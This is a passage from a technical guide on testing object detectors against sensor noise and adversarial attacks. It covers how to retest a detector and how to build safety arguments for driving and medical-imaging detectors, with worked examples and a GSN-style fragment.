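Raising the confidence threshold can only remove boxes from the output. If noise makes the detector miss a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.25, the detector will also miss that pedestrian in the same image at 0.4. It may also miss pedestrians it still found at 0.25, so the team has to attack those images again. Lowering the threshold may recover missed pedestrians, but the team then has to count false detections again. In *AdROD*'s example of an attacked stop sign, the lower threshold recovers the sign but also keeps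 a false detection that the higher one would have removed.

A new camera may change the requirement as well as the test results. If the focal length rises from 1,000 to 1,500 pixels, a pedestrian at 44 metres appears 58 pixels high instead of 39, which may make detection easier. If the new sensor is noisier at night, the detector must tolerate more unintended noise. Test images from the old camera cannot show either effect.

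### The retest

For new weights, the full retest has these steps:

1. Keep the specification from the previous test, including its levels, failure criterion and images. If the old levels no longer show where failures begin, add new ones without removing any.
2. Run the old and new versions on the clean images. Report both clean scores, and the share of objects that each version finds at level 0.
3. Run the new version on the noisy images saved from the old test. This takes one run of the detector per image. If these images alone cause more losses than the requirement allows, the new version has failed and the team can stop.
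4. Compute fresh noise against the new version at every level, using at least as many steps and restarts as before. Repeat the checks on the strength of the attack, because settings that worked on the old version may be too weak for the new one.
5. Add at least one attack that the developers did not use in training, preferably with a different aim. If they trained against vanishing attacks, for example, add one that creates false detections. Include a level above the highest one used in training.
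6. Repeat the tests with unintended noise, since training against computed noise may not help with fog or blur.
7. Compare the results object by object, and list every object that the old version withstood and the new one lost.

Failing the third step is a reason to reject a version, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness, because the saved noise was made for the old weights, as was the case with Winter and colleagues' retrained detectors.

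The list from the last step may matter more than the totals. Suppose the old version of the hospital's detector loses 12 of 300 tumours at 8 grey levels and the new version loses 10. The new version may have recovered 8 of those 12 and lost 6 that the old version detected. If 5 of those 6 are less than 20 pixels across, the update has probably weakened the detector on small tumours, and the hospital should test it on more small tumours before installing it.

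The new version also has to meet the requirement, with the same statistical confidence required of the first version. Losing 10 tumours instead of 12 is an improvement, but that is still more than 3 percent of the tumours, and the hospital's limit is 1 percent.

If the weights and the camera change together, the team should also run the old weights on images from the new camera. If the old weights miss the same objects in those images, the camera is the likely cause, and going back to the old weights would not help.

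## Using the results in a safety argument

A failure threshold alone does not show that a system is safe. If the hospital's detector still finds tumours at 8 grey levels, the team has to explain why 8 is enough, why the tested scans resemble those in the archive, and why the attacks were strong enough for the result to be trusted. In a safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case, the team writes this explanation down so that a reviewer who did not run the tests can check it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

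### Claims, evidence and the gap between them

Teams in many industries draw safety arguments as trees in goal structuring notation (GSN). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains the main elements. A goal is a claim that needs support, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". A strategy explains how the team divides the goal into smaller ones, for example by type of noise. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Context specifies what the words in a goal refer to, and an assumption is a condition the team takes as true. Another common notation, claims–arguments–evidence, organizes the same material under those three headings.

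Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) helps reviewers find missing steps, but it doesn't show whether a test was any good. A weak attack that found no failures looks as tidy in the diagram as a strong attack that found none. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN gives limited guidance on judging whether evidence is sufficient, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

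The hardest step in the argument is usually linking the detector's performance to the vehicle's safety. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sample claims from an earlier template. The top-level claim is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the bottom-level claim is that YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

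### From missed frames to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues connect the two levels with what they call a hazardous misperception pattern. This pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of detection errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. The crash rate for one pattern is the product of three quantities:

- how often the scenario occurs;
- how often the errors occur in that scenario;
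- how often a crash follows when they do.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the car once every 10 hours, the detector misses the pedestrian for six frames in a row in 1 of 1,000 such encounters, and half of those misses end in a crash. That gives one crash per 20,000 hours. The team adds up the crash rates for all failure patterns, plus an allowance for patterns it has not thought of, and compares the total with the highest crash rate it accepts.

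Noise affects the second quantity. Salay and colleagues break it down by conditions that affect perception, such as precipitation and lighting, and weight the error rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs. They then calculate the rate for a sequence of frames from the single-frame rate, which detector tests usually measure. This calculation depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. Errors caused by rain may be, but those caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface recur across frames. A printed adversarial pattern also stays in view across frames, so the team should not assume that the errors it causes are independent.

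Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to each measured rate. They use a normal approximation, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is safer when there are few misses.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from a contract under which the outputs meet certain guarantees whenever the inputs meet certain assumptions. Nobody can prove such a contract for every image a car might see, so the team infers that it holds from evidence, which Burton sorts into four categories. One category is direct measurement of the failure rate, which is rarely enough on its own because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs in operation, and failures cluster in particular conditions.

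A failure threshold belongs in the second category, which covers weaknesses in the model. Burton lists robustness to sensor noise and to adversarial examples among the properties that a requirement may cover. Evidence about safeguards that work during operation, such as plausibility checks, shows how many of the model's errors those safeguards stop. Burton also evaluates design-time measures, such as better training data, by how well they suppress the causes of the weaknesses. Results in one category can guide work in another. If attacks show that distant pedestrians have much lower thresholds than near ones, the team knows to collect more examples of distant pedestrians for the direct measurement.

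Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine two of these kinds of evidence into one number, the probability that a model misclassifies a random input from real operation. They use an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur, and the model's robustness around individual inputs. Robustness here depends on the proportion of small changes that cause an error, not on whether any such change exists. They argue that a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is neither necessary nor realistically achievable, because every practical application accepts some risk.

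That argument is good for sensor noise but not for an attacker. If one allowed change in a billion hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian counts as almost perfectly safe under this method, even though PGD might find that change in ten steps. Dong and colleagues also built their model for classifiers, so a team testing a detector would have to substitute its own failure criterion.

### Inputs outside the tested conditions

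Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, also account for the possibility that a system is used somewhere its developers never tested it. Their example is a component that recognizes stop signs on public streets in Germany. The target is 99.99 percent confidence that the component has at most a 0.002 probability of missing a stop sign without warning the rest of the system. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, it passes if it misses fewer than 149.

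That limit assumes that the car never leaves Germany and that the signs never change. If p(out) is the share of inputs from outside the intended conditions, the team has no representative tests for those inputs and has to assume that all of them fail:

p(unsafe) ≤ p(fail) × (1 − p(out)) + p(out).

If p(out) is 0.0005, the permitted failure rate in the test drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015, and the number of permitted misses from 148 to roughly 105. If p(out) is 0.002, no test result could meet the target. Kläs and colleagues estimate p(out) from data on where vehicles have driven, how often signs change, and expert judgement.

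A warning can reduce p(unsafe), because a miss counts as unsafe only if the component does not flag it. A team that claims this reduction has to measure it separately for each kind of noise. The alarm that Görnhardt and colleagues tested recognized attacked images well but was close to chance on Gaussian noise, so a team could claim almost no reduction from it in an argument about a noisy sensor.

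### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the whole development of a machine-learning component in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern with its own evidence. The safety requirements must include robustness as well as performance, and each requirement must be verified at least once, independently of the developers and with data they have not seen. The team also keeps a log of the tests, the reasons for them and their parameters. For an adversarial attack, the log is the natural place to record the number of steps, the step size and the restarts.

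Hawkins and colleagues doubt that an epsilon is useful on its own. They write that a user who knows a network withstands pixel changes below 0.06 on one image still knows little about how it handles rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, while the fog in an earlier example changed a coat by 82. They want teams to translate epsilon into something meaningful in context, such as a steering angle. Their criticism is correct for weather, but an intruder who edits a stored scan changes the pixel values directly, so grey levels are a meaningful unit for the hospital.

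*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, presents the most complete published safety case for a pedestrian detector. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent braking for things that aren't people. The safety case contains all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, although SMIRK is meant to work only on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

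Several of its requirements show how to write a claim that a test can check:

- The detector misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five frames, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The requirement on sequences is stricter than the one on single misses. A detector that missed 7 percent of frames independently would miss two or more frames in about 4 percent of sequences. To meet the 1 percent limit, it could miss at most about 3.3 percent of frames, or fewer if its misses cluster.

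The robustness requirements are much less specific. The detector has to recognize pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose, and perform as required in every situation within the intended conditions. None of these requirements specifies a noise level, and the conditions exclude dirt on the sensors and bad weather. Borg and colleagues also leave out attacks because ISO 21448, the standard they follow, excludes them. Someone adapting the case for a real car would have to add measured noise levels for the camera and a separate argument about security.

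Safety cases that cite attack results for an object detector are still hard to find. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a method for a driverless regional train, in which the team breaks down "lack of robustness" in the track detector into verifiable requirements. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) uses a safety-case pattern for an object detector that lists robustness among the properties to verify. In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) work through an example about adversarial robustness, but for large language models.

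### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Any attack that succeeds below the required level, even a crude one, is evidence against the detector, but how much a failed attack supports the detector depends on how strong the attack was.

How much a single failure proves depends on the claim. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one adversarial example refutes a certificate for that input, because the certificate rules out every failure within its limit. One example can't refute a claim about a failure rate, which allows for some failures. The hospital's limit is 1 percent of tumours at 8 grey levels. With 300 tumours from separate patients and 95 percent confidence, the possible results are:

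| Tumours lost | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The detector meets the limit against the attacks in the test |
| 1 to 6 | The sample is too small to decide |
| 7 or more | The detector exceeds the limit |

A stronger attack could change the first conclusion into the third, but it could not reverse the failure of a detector that had stopped detecting seven tumours. Before accepting a failure, the team should still check that the altered file is within the budget, the annotation is right, and the test used the installed version of the detector.

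Even a strong attack can miss weaknesses if the test uses only ordinary images. To look for such weaknesses in image classifiers, Jung and Szyller picked training images that an existing model could not easily distinguish from another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new model. They then searched for small changes that would make the new model predict the original label. With one common form of adversarial training and a budget of 8 grey levels, the search succeeded for 91.1 percent of the relabelled images that the model had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8 percent of correctly classified images.

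Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests leave systematic failures unobserved. Their comparison supports this less strongly than it appears to, because they chose images close to a decision boundary and then pushed the model back towards the label each image suggests. Their 91.1 percent figure does not estimate how many natural images are vulnerable. The method also requires training a new model, so it tests the training procedure more than the deployed model. A detector team can apply the idea with less work by attacking a separate set of objects that the detector barely finds, such as half-hidden pedestrians. It should report these results separately, because the set does not represent normal use.

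### Weighting unintended noise by exposure

Unintended noise has frequencies that a team can measure or look up, which makes it possible to combine results from several noise levels. Suppose a car spends its operating time in three conditions:

| Noise | Share of operating time | Pedestrians missed | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Medium | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.0245% |
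| High | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | – | 0.13% |

Almost three-quarters of the misses happen in low noise because the car spends most of its time there. If the team is unsure of the miss rates, it gains most from measuring the low-noise rate more precisely, because doubling that rate would raise the total to 0.22 percent, compared with 0.14 percent if the high-noise rate doubled.

The weights matter as much as the miss rates. In a foggier region, high noise might take up 1 percent of operating time, leaving less for low noise, and the total would then also be about 0.22 percent. The team needs the share of encounters with pedestrians, and operating time only approximates it. If people are more likely to step into the road in the dark, night-time noise deserves more weight than its share of operating time. Salay and colleagues similarly warn that rain is more common when the road is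 slippery, so treating visibility and braking distance as unrelated would underestimate the danger.

The average miss rate can also be acceptable while the rate in a particular condition is too high. This car is 100 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in high noise as in low noise. The requirement should therefore limit the miss rate in each condition as well as overall, or the car should slow down or hand over control when the noise is high.

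### Arguing about intended noise

A row for attacks would make no sense in the same table, because nobody can measure what share of encounters will involve one, and that share could rise suddenly if someone published an easy method. An attacker also chooses when to act, so the attack may coincide with the worst visibility.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines two assessments from the car industry's standards. For accidental hazards, a team rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. For attacks, it rates the impact and how feasible the attack is. In one example, a sticker on a vehicle makes a network detect an empty road. Pavlitska et al. rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, since the attacker has to get close to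 the vehicle. They rate the feasibility of adding manipulated images to the training data as high. They used their own judgement for these ratings to demonstrate the procedure, so a team should adopt the procedure but make its own ratings.

Pavlitska and colleagues also observe that the same sensitivity to small changes can cause accidents and help attackers. One test result may therefore support different claims in the two parts of the argument.

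For the hospital, the argument could cover who can edit the archive, how much work an attack takes, and what would expose it. The work involved gives little protection once an intruder has a copy of the detector, because computing the noise takes seconds or minutes. The failure threshold is mainly useful for judging whether the radiologist is a safeguard. The radiologist would probably notice the change if it takes 16 grey levels to hide a tumour, but has almost no chance if it takes only 1.

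Safeguards can fail from a common cause. If the key for signing files is on the same server as the archive, an intruder who breaks into that server can alter a scan and sign it again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such causes. Likewise, if three gradient-based attacks fail, the same masked gradient may have stopped all of them, so together they may support the claim no better than one.

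### A fragment for one detector

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the top claim of an argument should identify the model version, the conditions of use and the criteria for acceptable risk, among other things. The following fragment does this for the hospital's detector, using invented results. It would support the broader claim that an intruder can't secretly hide a tumour by editing a scan.

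| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the listed attacks change a stored scan by at most 8 grey levels, the detector loses fewer than 1 percent of the tumours it finds in the unaltered scan |
| Context: detector | Weights version 4.2; confidence threshold 0.25; IoU limit 0.5 |
| Context: noise | Maximum change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the 1024 × 1024 8-bit file before resizing |
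| Context: use | Archived scans from one type of scanner; a radiologist also reads every scan |
| Evidence: result | The attacks hid 1 of 480 tumours, each from a different patient; the 95 percent upper bound is just under 1 percent |
| Evidence: attack strength | Three gradient attacks with different losses, 100 steps and five restarts each; no new failures after step 60; a search without gradients found nothing further; at 128 grey levels the attacks hid every tumour |
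| Evidence: visibility | In a trial, radiologists noticed changes of more than 8 grey levels in 95 of 100 altered scans |
| Assumption | The 480 tumours resemble those in the archive |
| Assumption | An intruder can edit files but can't change the detector or its settings |
| Remaining doubt | A stronger attack may exist, and no proof covers 8 grey levels |
| Remaining doubt | Only 30 of the 480 tumours are less than 20 pixels across |

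The claim is limited to the listed attacks because the evidence covers only those. To make the broader claim, the team has to argue that an intruder is unlikely to have a much stronger attack. The first remaining doubt identifies that step for reviewers. The second doubt could lead the hospital to collect more examples of small tumours, or to have a second radiologist check for them.

A result this good would be unusual, since attacks with this budget have reduced ordinary detectors' mAP to nearly zero. If the attacks hid 96 of the 480 tumours, the claim would be false. The hospital could then train a more robust detector or rely on a different claim, such as "the archive rejects any scan whose signature does not match". That claim would need its own evidence, and the attack result would stay in the argument as the reason the hospital needs signatures.

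Even a short safety argument may leave out a necessary step. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), Cheng, Schuster and Burton examined a pedestrian detector whose software enlarges every box to cover the whole person. They first argued that the training images represent real operation and that the enlarged boxes cover every annotated box in those images. When they translated the argument into formal logic, the conclusion did not follow, because they had not stated that the annotated boxes contain the whole pedestrian.

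The hospital's fragment has the same gap, since it includes no claim that the annotations are correct. If annotators drew some boxes around harmless tissue, some of the 479 boxes the detector kept may not contain tumours. The hospital could close the gap by having a second radiologist check the annotations.

### Common faults

A threshold means little without a description of the attack used to find it. Detections may hold up to 8 grey levels because the detector is robust or because the attack's step size was badly chosen, as in the original test of AARD. A reviewer who is given only a threshold should treat it as an upper bound and ask for the attack record.

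Teams also cite mAP to support claims about individual people. If noise makes a detector miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, the average precision for pedestrians may fall by only about one point, even if all 10 were directly in front of the car. Gauerhof, in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, adds that a good benchmark rank is weak evidence of safety, because the best method may still not be good enough, and a method with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

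*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an image as unsafe if the detector entirely misses any pedestrian in it. In support, the paper cites FMVSS 127, an American safety rule that requires vehicles to pass every run of a mandated test. The measure suits the claim better than mAP does, but it depends on how crowded the images are. If the detector misses each person independently 1 percent of the time, it fails on 1 percent of images with one person and almost 10 percent of images with ten. The measure also counts a pedestrian as detected if any box overlaps them, however slightly.

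A box can meet an IoU limit and still be unsafe. Cheng and colleagues show a box that has an IoU above 0.5 but lies inside the pedestrian's outline. A car that treats everything outside the box as free space could hit the part of the person that the box leaves out. A box much larger than the person can have an IoU below 0.5 and still keep the car away. If the planner adds no safety margin around boxes, the claim should be that the box contains the whole pedestrian.

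Teams sometimes cite random-noise results as evidence of security, even though Görnhardt and colleagues found a gap between random noise and attacks. The opposite mistake is to use the failure rate under attack to predict accidents. A detector that loses 80 percent of pedestrians under attack at 4 grey levels may lose hardly any to sensor noise of the same size, so a team that confused the two might reject a detector that is adequate for a system no attacker can reach.

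### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics object that figures such as 0.13 percent make a safety argument look more exact than it is. Some inputs are measurements and others are guesses, but the final figure doesn't show which are which. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method that calculates how strongly evidence supports a claim. Experts apparently have to supply the values in its equations, and the method doesn't specify how they should arrive at them.

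Combining confidence figures can hide a missing claim. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a team could be 100 percent confident in both of the original supporting claims, and a standard rule for combining evidence would then give 100 percent confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion didn't follow without the missing claim about annotations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a combined figure is at most an upper bound on confidence in the conclusion.

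The stop-sign example has a similar weakness. Its 99.99 percent confidence level accounts for chance in the selection of test images. But the share of inputs from outside the intended conditions is partly an expert estimate, and an error of 0.0015 in that estimate would use up the rest of the target. Testing more images cannot compensate for such an error.

The objection is right about any single figure for confidence in the whole argument, and teams should not calculate one. It is much weaker against the separate figures. Another team can check the count in "the attacks hid 1 of 480 tumours", and can use weather and traffic records to correct an estimated exposure of 0.1 percent. Without the numbers, a reviewer would have only words such as "rare" and "robust", which are harder to prove wrong.

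To reduce the risk of false precision, the team can mark each figure as a count, an estimate or a judgement, and give a range for estimates and judgements. It should then recalculate the result with the least favourable values. If the high-noise share in the car example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percent, the overall miss rate is between 0.13 and 0.22 percent. The detector would meet a limit of 0.3 percent across that whole range, but whether it met a limit of 0.15 percent would depend on the true share. For attacks, the team should report the counts and the attack record, but not a probability that the system is secure.

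### When to reopen the argument

A safety argument applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, so the team should list in advance the events that would reopen it:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, camera or image compression | The test results | Retest the detector |
| A stronger attack appears | The claim that the attacks were strong enough | Run it on the saved test images |
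| The detector fails in service at a noise level it had passed | The miss rates or the choice of test images | Reproduce the failure and look for similar cases |
| The system enters a new region or season | The exposure weights and the assumed conditions | Measure the new conditions and recalculate |
| A safeguard disappears, such as the radiologist's second look | The required level | Derive the requirement again |

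In Salay and colleagues' template, replacing the detector directly affects only one part of the safety argument, the error rates for single frames. The scenarios and their frequencies usually stay the same, unless the driving policy compensated for a weakness of the old detector, for example by avoiding busy roads.

The team will notice some of these events only if it looks for them. AMLAS requires the team to monitor the important assumptions throughout operation and to plan for what happens when one no longer holds. For example, if a team tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car should measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The team also has to log erroneous outputs, which may reveal a rising miss rate before it causes an accident. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes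 updating the confidence in an argument while the system is running.

That paper also cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which defines a valid argument as one in which valid evidence supports every claim. By this definition, one outdated test result can make the argument invalid until the team replaces that result. The team should therefore decide beforehand how the system will operate in the meantime. The hospital could have a second radiologist read every scan, and the car maker could lower the maximum speed or suspend driving at night.
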